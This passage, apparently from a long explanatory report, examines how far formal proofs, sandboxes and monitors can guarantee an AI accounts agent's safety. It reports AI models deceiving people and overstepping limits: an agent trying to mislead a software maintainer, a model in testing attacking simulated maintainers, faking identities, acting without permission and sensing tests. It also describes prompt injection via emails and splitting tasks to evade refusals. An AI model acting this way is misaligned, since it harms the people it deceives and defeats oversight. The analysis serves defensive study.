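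AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they could write to almost anyone. They did not escape from their sandbox, and AISI found no sign that they had tried. A proof that the sandbox enforced its rules would have remained true throughout the incident. The accounts assistant's contact rule would have stopped the agent from reaching the maintainer, but not from trying the same thing on the clerk.

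OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. The company's safety overview describes Astra as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned or destructive actions in realistic workplace tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes one OpenAI comparison in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

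Independent tests were less favourable. Socket, a security company, reports from OpenAI's system card that Astra attacked simulated software maintainers and created fake identities. Sometimes it asked for permission and carried on without receiving it. Transformer, a news site about AI, adds that Astra is remarkably aware of being tested, so its good results may partly reflect that awareness. Because the maintainers were simulated, these tests show only that a newer model may also attempt this kind of deception, not whether real people would have given in.

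### Why did the maintainer refuse?

The experimental results seem inconsistent with the incident. Most participants without a warden went along with the AI, and the testers approved almost every dangerous command, but the maintainer did not give in to a more capable model.

One refusal is not much evidence. If maintainers yielded 65.4% of the time, as the participants did, about one in three would still refuse. Because Demir had warned the maintainer, the participants who had a warden are a better comparison. They resisted about 70% of the time, so a refusal was the more likely outcome by the study's figures.

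The maintainer's position was also easier than the clerk's. Maintainers expect strangers to send them bad code and lose little by rejecting it. Demir could run the code safely and see what it did, whereas the clerk has no equally reliable way to check whether a supplier is genuine. The argument took place in public, where an outsider could join in, while the assistant's message about Brown Ltd arrives in the clerk's private inbox from a system her own firm installed.

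AISI doesn't treat the outcome as proof that human judgement is enough. It reports that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Demir's case supports this, since he wavered when two apparent strangers contradicted him, even though he had already found the harmful code.

How often the clerk makes a harmful decision depends on how often the assistant tries to mislead her and how often she yields. If it sends her 10,000 requests a year and one in 1,000 is a harmful deception, she faces ten deceptions a year. She would accept six or seven of them if she yielded as often as participants without a warden, and about three if she yielded as often as those with one. If only one request in 100,000 were a harmful deception, she would accept fewer than one every ten years at either rate.

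The experiments give a rough idea of how often untrained people give in when an AI tries to talk them into a harmful decision, but nobody has measured how often an agent doing ordinary office work would try. AISI's exercise shows only that at least one model tried in at least one setting.

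## Can permitted actions add up to harm?

The paying rule lets the accounts assistant pay an approved supplier up to £1,000 at a time, but it doesn't limit the number of payments. If the assistant makes fifty payments of £900 in one afternoon, each one obeys the rule, and £45,000 leaves the account. The proof is still valid, because the policy Π applies to one step at a time and no single step violates it. This can happen without deception or malice, for example if a supplier's computer sends the same invoice fifty times and the assistant keeps no record of what it has paid.

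AI models that refuse harmful requests have a similar weakness. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) cites an experiment by Kothamasu and colleagues in which models refused 88% to 96% of harmful tasks when they saw the whole task. When the researchers split the tasks into harmless-looking parts and gave each part to a separate session, the refusal rate fell to between 5.5% and 16.6%.

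### Keeping a running total

The engineer can fix the fifty payments by making the sandbox remember. She adds a number to the state, spent(s), which holds the total that the assistant has paid out today, and sets a second limit of £5,000 a day. The paying rule becomes:

e = paid(x, n) ⇒ x ∈ Approved(s) and 0 < n ≤ 1000 and spent(s) + n ≤ 5000

She also has to specify how the total changes. After a payment of n pounds, spent(s′) = spent(s) + n. After a read, a message or a refused request, spent(s′) = spent(s).

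The proof needs one more invariant, that the total never exceeds £5,000. This is true at the start of the day, when the total is £0. Only a payment can raise the total, and the sandbox sends a payment only if the new total is within the limit. The assistant can therefore make five payments of £900, and the sandbox refuses the sixth, which would bring the total to £5,400.

How well this rule limits payments depends on how the sandbox keeps the total. If the total returns to zero at midnight, the assistant can pay out £4,500 just before midnight and £4,500 just after. A limit on every 24-hour period prevents this, but the sandbox then has to store the time of each payment, and the guarantee depends on an accurate clock. The sandbox must also check and update the total in a single step. Otherwise, two requests for £400 could arrive together when the total is £4,500, both pass the check, and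 bring the total to £5,300.

At five payments a day, the assistant can still pay out the whole £45,000 in ten days. The daily limit gives the firm time to notice, but only a limit over a longer period caps the loss. If the firm runs three assistants with a separate total for each, they can pay out £15,000 a day between them. To limit the firm's spending, the engineer has to keep a single total at a point that every payment passes through.

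### True messages that mislead together

A running total works because the harm from many payments is a sum, and the sandbox records every amount. Other harmful combinations of actions have no amounts to add. Suppose the firm widens the contact rule so that the assistant can write to the purchasing manager as well as the clerk. An invoice arrives from Brown Ltd, which does not exist. The assistant tells the manager, "Accounts has received an invoice from Brown Ltd for £900." It then tells the clerk, "The purchasing manager knows about Brown Ltd's invoice."

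Both statements are true. But the manager assumes that accounts will check the supplier, and the clerk assumes that the manager ordered the goods, so she adds Brown Ltd to the list. The proof doesn't cover even an agent that persuades a single operator, and this case is harder to catch because both messages would pass a perfect lie detector.

The engineer could have the sandbox limit the number of messages, or the number of people the assistant may write to in a day. But an honest assistant might send the same two messages about a real supplier. The harm depends on what each person believes the other has checked, which the sandbox does not record.

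### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

When it runs, the sandbox acts as a monitor. It watches the assistant's requests and blocks any that would break a rule. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out in 2000 what monitors of this kind can and cannot do. Call the sequence of steps in a run its history. A monitor has the history so far, but it has no information about what the agent will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider concludes that a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

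1. Whether a history obeys the rule depends on that history alone, and not on what else the system might have done.
2. Once a history has broken the rule, no later event can put it right.
3. Every history that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property. Informally, it means that some bad thing never happens. Let P be the set of histories that obey the rule, and let σ[..i] be the part of the history σ up to step i. P is a safety property if, for every σ:

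σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ P

The daily limit is a safety property because a history breaks it as soon as the total passes £5,000, and nothing afterwards can change that. "The firm eventually pays every approved invoice" is not a safety property, because the firm could always pay a waiting invoice later, so the rule never definitely fails. Schneider's monitors can stop wrong payments, but they can't enforce this rule because they can't make the assistant pay an invoice.

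A monitor can't enforce some safety properties either. For example, it can't guarantee that no invoice waits longer than 30 days, because it enforces rules by stopping actions, and it can't stop time from passing.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending anything after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "has not read" and "has read". Reading a file moves it to the second state, where it blocks every message. A firm could use this rule to protect its payroll file, although the rule would also block messages unrelated to payroll. Like effect exclusivity, the rule works only if the engineer has identified every way of sending a message.

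Engineers can build a long policy out of short ones by running several monitors together. If one monitor enforces the daily limit and another enforces the rule about files, running both enforces both rules. An extra monitor only removes possible histories, and removing histories can never break a safety property.

Moon and Varshney's policies can express rules of this kind if the state records enough about the past, such as a total, a yes-or-no entry or a complete log. Some rules would need a record that grows forever, but Schneider thought the rules people want in practice need only modest storage.

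### Why a monitor can miss a leak

Noninterference fails the first of Schneider's conditions, because a leak like the one through the timing of Smith Ltd's payment appears only when someone compares two runs. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave rules like this their name. An ordinary property is a set of histories, and a system satisfies it if all the system's possible histories are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of histories. A system satisfies it if the system's possible histories, taken together, form one of the permitted sets. If T is the set of everything the system might do:

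- T satisfies the property P if T ⊆ P;
- T satisfies the hyperproperty **H** if T ∈ **H**.

A limit on the average response time over all runs is another hyperproperty, because one slow run is acceptable if the others are fast enough.

With hyperproperties, an extra rule can do damage. Suppose the assistant decides at random whether to pay an invoice today or tomorrow, whatever the balance. All four combinations are possible:

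| | Pays today | Pays tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| High balance | Possible | Possible |
| Low balance | Possible | Possible |

At first, Smith Ltd learns nothing about the firm's balance from the date of its payment. The firm then adds a rule against overdrafts, a safety property that forbids same-day payments when the balance is low. The sandbox enforces the rule perfectly, but this creates a leak, because Smith Ltd can now infer from a same-day payment that the balance is high.

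A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, such as never letting the assistant read the balance. This would also block harmless uses of the balance and require dropping the overdraft rule.

A proof can do more than a monitor because it can cover all of a program's possible histories in advance. The theorems about seL4 and LLMbda do this for pairs of runs. Clarkson and Schneider show that invariants can also be used to prove a hyperproperty if a fixed number of histories is enough to expose any violation. When that number is two, an engineer can treat two copies of the program as one larger program and prove an invariant about the pair. Clarkson and Schneider did not find a complete method for all hyperproperties.

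### Where can a right end up?

So far, the assistant's permissions have changed only when the clerk edited the supplier list. But some agents can start helpers and pass on some of their own rights, and the helpers may do the same. Even if each transfer is permitted, the firm would want to know whether some sequence of transfers could give an agent that reads strangers' email the right to make payments.

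Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no method can answer this question for every system. Their model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. Each cell lists the rights that the row has over the column. A fixed set of commands changes the table. A command first checks that certain rights are present, and then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns. A command for passing rights to a helper might be:

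delegate(a, h, t): if a owns h, and a may use t, then add "may use" to the cell for h and t.

A command leaks a right if it puts the right into a cell that didn't contain it. The system is safe for that right if no sequence of commands, of any length, can leak it.

Harrison and colleagues prove that a table of access rights can imitate any computation by using it to simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each row of the table stands for one square of the tape, and the row's rights over itself show which symbol is in that square. Each row owns the next, which keeps the squares in order, and a command creates a new row whenever the machine needs more tape. One right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. A method that could always tell whether this right can leak could therefore also tell whether any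 given computation will ever finish, which mathematicians have known since the 1930s to be impossible.

The theorem covers all systems that fit the model, and the question is easier for some of them:

- If each command makes only one change to the table, a method exists, but the time it needs almost certainly grows exponentially in the worst case.
- If no command can create rows or columns, a method also exists, but it is probably just as impractical for large tables.
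- In the take-grant model, rights spread only when one program takes them from another or grants them to another, along links that permit this. The time needed to answer the question grows only in proportion to the size of the system.

The seL4 kernel uses a variant of the third model. In *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*, Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone describe a machine-checked proof that the question is decidable for this variant, and use it to show how designers can keep groups of programs isolated. Their analysis mainly covers permission, meaning the rights a program holds directly. It leaves out most of what authority adds, which is what the program can bring about through others.

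In *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found and repaired two mistaken arguments in the 1976 paper. Several textbooks had copied the mistake in one of them, the argument about commands that make a single change. The main theorem stands, and Tripunitara and Li showed that it also holds for other reasonable definitions of a leak.

Harrison and colleagues wrote that their theorem "should not dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems. The theorem meant only that those people had to work on restricted systems or individual cases, which they presumably knew already.

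Franco and Gershenson's paper calls for a similar reading. They consider agents that can run any program on a general computer, and prove that no algorithm can always predict whether such an agent will run a program that behaves in some dangerous way. Limits on the agent's memory, stored values and running time make the question decidable, but still impractical. Suppose the agent remembers the last L results, each a whole number from 0 to B. A checker that can only test how the agent responds may have to try this many different situations:

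(B + 1)^L + L − 1

With ten results of one digit each, that is about ten billion.

Despite its title, Franco and Gershenson's paper doesn't contradict Moon and Varshney, who verified something about an agent. Its theorem rules out a single method for all such agents, whereas Moon and Varshney proved particular rules for one sandbox they chose. Their sandbox also doesn't have to predict exactly which requests would cause harm, since it may refuse harmless ones. The theorem matters most to a firm that gives its agent the action run(c), which the accounts assistant doesn't have.

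### When two secure parts leak together

If two agents each satisfy noninterference, a firm might expect the pair to satisfy it too. A small example shows why this can fail. Agent A knows a secret digit s, which is 1 if the bank balance is above £10,000 and 0 otherwise. Each agent tosses a coin to choose 0 or 1 and sends the result privately to the other. Call A's result a and B's result b. Each agent then publishes one digit:

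- A publishes the remainder when s + a + b is divided by 2.
- B publishes the remainder when a + b is divided by 2.

Each agent is secure by itself. A's coin makes its published digit equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever s and b are, so outsiders who see only that digit learn nothing about either. B's coin hides a in the same way. But the coins cancel out when someone compares the two digits, which match when s = 0 and differ when s = 1, so anyone who sees both knows the secret.

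The leak depends on messages going in both directions. If B doesn't send its coin toss to A, A publishes the remainder of s + a. Comparing the two digits then gives only the remainder of s + b, in which B's coin toss still hides s. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved more generally that noninterference still holds when the connections between systems contain no feedback. They also gave a method for connecting systems safely when there is feedback. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes a stronger property, restrictiveness, which the whole system has whenever all its parts have it.

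Agents in a team usually answer each other, which creates feedback between them. A firm that buys two agents with separate proofs of noninterference therefore needs either a third proof covering the pair or proof that each agent has a stronger property.

Rights can combine, just as information can. If one agent can approve payments and another can send approved payments, neither can pay anyone alone, but together they can. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) studies combinations like this, where a result requires several abilities at once. An ordinary graph, with arrows from one node to another, needs extra nodes to represent them. Spera's method starts with all the team's abilities, adds every result whose requirements are all present, and repeats until nothing new appears. This is quick to compute and finds dangers that checking each agent separately would miss.

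Spera says that the underlying mathematics is not new. He argues that the problem is common in practice, because 42.6% of 900 recorded runs with several tools contained a step that needed more than one earlier result. Most such steps are presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how often permitted abilities combine to cause harm.

### A team of accounts agents on seL4

Alhindi tried a whole-team check on the five accounts agents in his seL4 prototype, which together do much the same job as the accounts assistant. The email agent reads messages from suppliers. The invoice agent compares invoices with the firm's orders and receipts. The approval agent approves payments, and the payment agent makes them. A coordinator divides the work and maintains the bank's list of payees.

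In the bank program, approving and paying are separate functions, and no agent has capabilities for both. Agents can hand work to each other only along links that the designer chose before the system started. The kernel attaches the caller's identity to every call, so a hijacked agent can't record an approval under another agent's name.

Alhindi checked this design against the Rule of Two, a rule of thumb from Meta. It allows an agent at most two of three properties:

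- U: it reads text that outsiders may have written.
- P: it can see private data.
- C: it can change something or send something out of the system.

Each of the five agents obeys the rule alone. But the agents pass text to each other, so Alhindi's program also traces where text can travel. Let R(U) be the set of agents that outsiders' text can reach, directly or through other agents, and let R(P) be the same for private data. The team breaks the rule if:

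there is an agent in both R(U) and R(P) that has property C

Four of the five agents meet this condition. Text from an email can pass from the email agent to the invoice agent and on to the coordinator, and it can reach the other two through a shared ledger. The program takes its list of links from the same specification that determines what the kernel allows, so the list can't omit a link because somebody forgot to document it.

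Alhindi tested the danger by running the team 40 times with an email that contained a hidden instruction to change a supplier's bank details. The instruction reached the coordinator in 23 runs, and the coordinator followed it in seven of those. No payment went to the wrong account during the test because the approvals had used the old details, but the next payment would have gone there.

Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple program with no AI model. It extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each email and discards everything else. In another 40 runs, the instruction never reached any agent. The repair depends on that program working properly, and it suits this job because the team needs only those four facts. It would not suit a team that answers customers' letters, because that team would have to read them.

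A second experiment used AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Garby and colleagues tested LLMbda. When the agent had capabilities for every function, 48% of attacks succeeded (358 of 747). When it had capabilities only for the functions its task required, 7% succeeded (52 of 747). With no attack under way, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 68% to 58%, but there were only 37 tasks, so the difference could be due to chance. In a harsher test, Alhindi replaced the AI model with a script that made every call an attack needed, and the kernel still stopped the attack in 181 of 249 cases.

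Every attack that succeeded with the limited capabilities used only functions that the user's own task required. About half used the function for sending money, which the agent needed to pay a bill, to send money to the attacker. The kernel does not check whether a permitted call is right, so it would also let the approval agent approve a false invoice. The accounts assistant's paying rule would stop payments to recipients not on the approved list. Alhindi suggests adding such checks in a separate component that no agent can bypass.

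The fall from 48% to 7% is probably close to the best case. Alhindi took each agent's capabilities from the benchmark's own solution to the task, but a firm usually has to grant capabilities before it knows the task. All the agents used one small, older model, GPT-4o mini, and another model might follow hidden instructions more or less often. The whole-team check also assumes that the team stays the same. If agents can create new agents, the check has to account for each change as it happens, and the designer has to choose rules that make it possible to determine whether rights can leak.

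### What does the sandbox have to record?

A proof can cover a combination of permitted actions if the engineer can describe the harm in terms of the state that the sandbox records. For example, the sandbox must record total spending to enforce a spending limit, and who approved each invoice to stop people from paying invoices they approved. A proof that rules out leaks covers only the inputs and outputs in the formal model. A proof can't cover the two true messages about Brown Ltd, because the state doesn't record what the clerk believes about the manager.

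Somebody also has to anticipate the harmful combination of permitted actions. Suppose the firm limits payments to £2,000 a month for each supplier, and a fraudster gets two companies onto the approved list. The assistant can pay £2,000 to each without breaking the rule, because the state doesn't show that one person owns both. The engineer can add the owner's name to each supplier's record and limit the total for each owner, and Dafny can check a proof that the new rule holds. But the name in the record is whatever the clerk typed in, so the fraudster can evade the limit by giving the clerk two different names.

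## Can the proof cover the world outside, people included?

The sandbox's records can't show who really owns a supplier. One response is to include such facts in the mathematics by describing the world outside the computer as well as the software inside it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defined a family of proposals for doing this and named it guaranteed safe AI.

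They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They argue that testing alone can't give this kind of confidence in an AI system. A guaranteed safe system has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects the outside world;
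- a specification, which describes the effects that are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces evidence that anyone can audit that the AI satisfies the specification, according to the world model.

The definition adds a criterion for each component:

1. The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or an upper limit on a probability.
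3. The world model covers every future effect of the AI and its environment that is relevant to the specification. If possible, it errs on the side of including too much.

The world model can leave out what the clerk believes if the specification requires only that the assistant pay listed suppliers. But if the specification requires that the firm lose no money to fraud, the effect of a message on the clerk is relevant, and a world model without her does not meet the definition.

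### From outputs to outcomes

The paying rule concerns the sandbox's outputs, but Dalrymple and colleagues want to verify outcomes, meaning the effects of those outputs on the world. Let w be the state of the world, and let Genuine(w) be the set of companies that really supply the firm.

| Kind of rule | Rule |
|---|---|
| Output | The assistant pays x ⇒ x ∈ Approved(s) |
| Outcome | The firm pays x ⇒ x ∈ Genuine(w) |

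The sandbox can check the output rule against its own records, but not the outcome rule, because those records don't show which companies are genuine. A verifier would have to derive the outcome rule from a world model that connects the assistant's actions to w. The outcome rule also covers payments the clerk makes herself.

Few outcomes in an office are certain, so a realistic rule would limit a probability. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives a sample specification that compares two versions of events, one in which the AI acts and one in which it does nothing. For the accounts office it would be:

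P(fraud costs the firm money when the assistant acts, but would not have if the assistant had done nothing) < 1/10,000

The comparison leaves out frauds that would have succeeded anyway, such as a fraudster phoning the clerk directly. The rule is close to what a manager might take "verified" to mean.

Some outcomes are hard to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so the rule needs a very detailed world model. The rule could instead forbid advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to find out what the AI believes.

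They suggest that a rule for the whole system is sometimes easier to write than a rule for one part. Engineers can specify that a self-driving car must not hit anyone, even if they can't define what it means for its vision software to recognise a pedestrian correctly. Similarly, the firm can forbid payments to fraudsters without defining an honest message. But this moves the difficulty from the specification to the world model, which must now describe how the clerk responds to messages.

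### How strong can each component be?

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety each option would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so Level 3 on one is not equivalent to Level 3 on another.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contains hidden assumptions about the world | None | No quantitative guarantee |
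| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box | Human judges assess safety | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, tested against models made by people | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | Tests generated at random from a template |
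| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Formal rules in which neural networks define some of the terms | An automated search for failures, guided by the AI's responses |
| 5 | None; the rules must hold in every possible world | Rules written by AI, with every part audited by people | A search that also uses the AI's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties | A method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
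| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same eventual coverage, with a search of internal states |
| 8 | | | Eventual coverage, with a known limit on what remains unchecked at any time |
| 9 | | | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | A proved limit, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The 2024 paper "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8 or above on its scale. It expresses the hope that AI will take over the specialised labour this requires, and AI has begun to do so in Anthropic's work on open-source libraries.

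The proof of the paying rule ranks high on two of the scales. It is close to Level 5 for world models because it holds whatever suppliers, banks or clerks do and so needs no model of them, though it still assumes that the machine underneath works. Its verifier is at Level 9. Its specification is only at Level 3 because the rule covers a limited property. If the firm replaced the paying rule with a rule against losing money to fraud, the proof would need a world model, because the new rule fails in any possible world where the clerk pays a fraudster.

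Engineers have written adequate world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. For systems that deal directly with people or the world economy, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that AI would have to write the model or learn it from data. They warn that many learned models are confidently wrong in new situations. A guaranteed safe system may combine models of different strengths, such as a very strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

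### Proof down to the hardware

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Both also co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, which describes the proposal to build "provably compliant systems" from the physical level upwards. The simplest parts, such as sensors, memory and processors, would come with physics-based proofs that they meet their specifications, and would be guaranteed to reveal any failure or tampering. Engineers would combine these parts into larger systems, whose proofs would build on the proofs of the parts.

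The proposal addresses a real weakness in formal verification. Attackers have exploited physical properties of hardware to break into formally verified systems whose proofs assumed the hardware would work as intended. Tegmark and Omohundro would also replace neural networks, where possible, with ordinary, verifiable programs. An AI could write those programs, or researchers could use automated tools to extract them from a trained network. People would only need to understand the proof checker, which can be as short as a few hundred lines of code.

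Several of the applications need no detailed world model. They include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, AI chips that work only in one place or for a limited time, and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues think such partial successes would be useful even if the most ambitious plans fail.

In the accounts office, provably compliant hardware would remove some of the assumptions about the machine the software runs on but would have little effect on persuasion. If the clerk gives her password to someone she trusts, that person has the right credentials, and the proof about logging in still holds.

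### How do you put a clerk into a world model?

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that world models will often have to include human behaviour. They doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both highly accurate and understandable, and they note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They instead suggest using nondeterminism, where the world model includes a set of ways a person might behave without saying how likely each is. The verifier then has to prove that the specification holds for all of them.

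Moon and Varshney treat the AI in much the same way, but their sandbox can block its forbidden requests. The verified software does nothing to stop the clerk from making a bad decision.

The formal definition also allows probabilities. A world model is a function:

m : S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S))

S is the set of world states, A is the set of actions, and O is the set of things the agent may observe. Δ means "probability distributions over" and 𝒫 means "sets of". For each state and action, the world model returns a set of probability distributions over the agent's observation and the next state.

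If the set contains one distribution, the model might give the clerk an error rate of exactly 1%, which Dalrymple calls Bayesian uncertainty. If the set contains many, the model might place her error rate at an unknown point between 0% and 1%. This is Knightian uncertainty, and the verifier has to allow for the worst case.

Let h be the clerk's history, which is everything she has read and done so far, including every message from the assistant. Let K(h) be the set of things she might do next. What the verifier can prove about the office depends on which behaviours the engineer puts in K(h).

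Suppose first that the clerk may do anything, so K(h) always contains every action open to her. The verifier then finds a short counterexample to the rule against fraud, in which she adds Brown Ltd to the list and the assistant pays it £900. She might do this without receiving a message. The paying rule still holds, and so does the £5,000 daily limit on the assistant's payments. But the clerk can also approve larger payments, so if the account contains £200,000, the best limit the verifier can prove on the firm's total loss is £200,000. This result holds however persuasive the assistant is, but the firm learns little from it.

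Now suppose that the clerk never adds a supplier she hasn't verified:

for every h: add(x) ∈ K(h) ⇒ x ∈ Verified

If the firm verified its original 50 suppliers, "every supplier on the list is verified" is an invariant. It is true at the start, and it stays true because the assistant's actions don't change the list and the clerk adds only verified suppliers. The assistant therefore never pays an unverified supplier. If the clerk also approves larger payments only to verified suppliers, the firm never pays one either.

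This is a much stronger result, and Dafny could check the proof. The assumption about persuasion is in the words "for every h". Because h includes the assistant's messages, the engineer is assuming that no message, or series of messages over several years, could lead the clerk to skip the check. The firm wanted to know whether that was true. The proof also doesn't show that a verified supplier is genuine, since an accomplice may have answered the phone when the clerk called.

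A more realistic clerk makes mistakes. Call a request false if it asks her to add a supplier that isn't genuine, and suppose she accepts each false request with probability at most p, whatever has happened before. She then rejects k false requests in a row with probability at least (1 − p)^k, so:

P(she accepts at least one) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^k

For ten false requests, the limits are:

| Highest chance of accepting each request (p) | Limit on the chance of accepting at least one |
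|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 9.6% |
| 30% | 97% |
| 100% | 100% |

The chance that the clerk grants a false request, p, is 0 for a clerk who never adds a false supplier and 100% for one who may do anything. Meeting Dalrymple's sample limit of 1 in 10,000 over ten false requests requires a p of at most about 1 in 100,000. The sandbox can't distinguish false requests from true ones, so it can limit the number of false requests, k, only by limiting all requests. If it allows 10,000 a year, the proof must cover the case where they are all false, which requires a p of at most about 1 in 100 million. In the experiments with hidden goals, people made the choice the AI wanted tens of percent of the time.

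The value of p also has to hold for the most persuasive message the assistant could send. Suppose there are 1,000 possible messages. The clerk has a 0.1% chance of believing each of 999 of them and a 90% chance of believing the other one. If the firm measured her error rate with messages picked at random, it would get about 0.2%. But an assistant that knew which message to send would succeed 90% of the time.

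Even a careful measurement may go out of date because people adapt. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely. If human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, that record is no longer good evidence of how safe the cars are. The clerk may likewise check less as she gets used to the assistant.

The engineer has to choose how large a set of behaviours to allow, and a larger set makes the assumption safer but the theorem weaker. A nondeterministic model still relies on an assumption about what people can be persuaded to do, but it makes that assumption explicit. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least states them. A manager who reads "the clerk accepts at most 1 false request in 100 million"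 can see that the claim is implausible, which the word "verified" alone would not reveal.

They also recommend checking the world model while the system runs, and switching to a trusted backup if events contradict it. If the firm discovers that the clerk has added one false supplier, it has good reason to reject a model with p = 1 in 100 million and suspend payments to new suppliers. But a false supplier looks like any other new supplier until somebody discovers the fraud, and by then the money may be gone.

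### Persuading the people who write the model

Somebody also has to write the world model and the specification. In Dalrymple's plan, AI systems would help by discussing risks with the people affected, questioning scientists and proposing changes. People would audit every change. The people who decide what the proof means would therefore take advice from an AI.

Dalrymple wanted the AI systems that help write these models to be roughly as capable as humans, while the agent under verification might be far more capable. Limiting the helper systems this way reduces the danger, but perhaps not by much when the danger is persuasion, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models already persuade people better than human experts do.

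Unlike the clerk, auditors can take weeks over a formal model and use a program to find cases in which a proposed rule gives a bad result. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis for the programme that Dalrymple started, gives high priority to such tools. She writes that as AI takes over the proofs, what people have to trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She also lists the amount of help AI can give as an open question, since it depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI is.

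### What happened to the plan at ARIA

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funding body, committed £59 million to these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple published the programme's first thesis in February 2024. He proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would work out the consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. He hoped that success in at least one real industry would lead to a worldwide consensus on using the most advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees.

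His suggested applications included electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials. He looked for problems that scientists already understood and that were predictable in principle. A clerk's response to a persuasive message fits neither condition well. He also contrasted the businesses he had in mind, where reliability is essential, with "entertainment, media, advertising, and sales", the last two of which depend on persuasion.

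By June 2025 the plan included a "secure production facility", described in ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), where frontier AI would remain contained while it produced narrower AI applications with mathematical guarantees. A firm would receive a verified product and have no contact with the AI that made it. ARIA offered £18 million to a single non-profit organisation. It excluded for-profit companies, and universities as direct hosts, because it didn't expect them to meet its governance and security standards.

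ARIA never made the award. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 ARIA interview, Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary AI development would soon produce many of the abilities the new organisation was supposed to create. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have chosen none of the applicants.

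ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems. It explains on the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, that AI had advanced faster than it projected. ARIA had supposed that developers might not release high-risk models openly, and it now considered this disproved. The original plan made most sense if the most dangerous models stayed private, because containing one model in a secure facility does little about others that developers have made available to the public.

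Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, took over as programme director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. Under her thesis, the £18 million now goes to software tools that help AI agents produce proofs. She thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027.

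ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement, not because world models failed or people proved impossible to model. But the change has delayed the programme's main test of whether guarantees about outcomes work outside a computer. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to physical systems and scientific models, and some earlier projects continue. In one, the company HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of funded projects also includes a team at Oxford working on the "formal certification of AI agents in the world".

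ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from "containing AI agents" to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme's main page gives no further detail about the containment work. In its *Safeguarded AI* funding notice for this area, ARIA asks for software components whose key security properties have machine-checked proofs, under clearly stated threat models and assumptions. A containment project on those terms would be closer to Moon and Varshney's work than to the gatekeeper of 2024. It would prove what the software does and state as assumptions anything the proof needed to be true of the clerk.

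## What is the guarantee worth if the model or the rules are wrong?

A proof about the accounts assistant shows that the rule holds if the mathematical description is accurate. Dafny still accepts the proof if the description is inaccurate or the rule isn't the one the firm wanted, because the mathematics is the same. The firm therefore has to know what kinds of error are possible and how much protection remains under each.

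### Three errors in the accounts office

Smith Ltd is on the approved list with an account number that was correct when the clerk entered it. In June a fraudster takes control of that account. When the assistant tries to pay a £400 invoice, the sandbox finds Smith Ltd on the list and allows the payment, so the fraudster receives the money. The paying rule held at every step. The error is in the firm's records, which still link that account to Smith Ltd.

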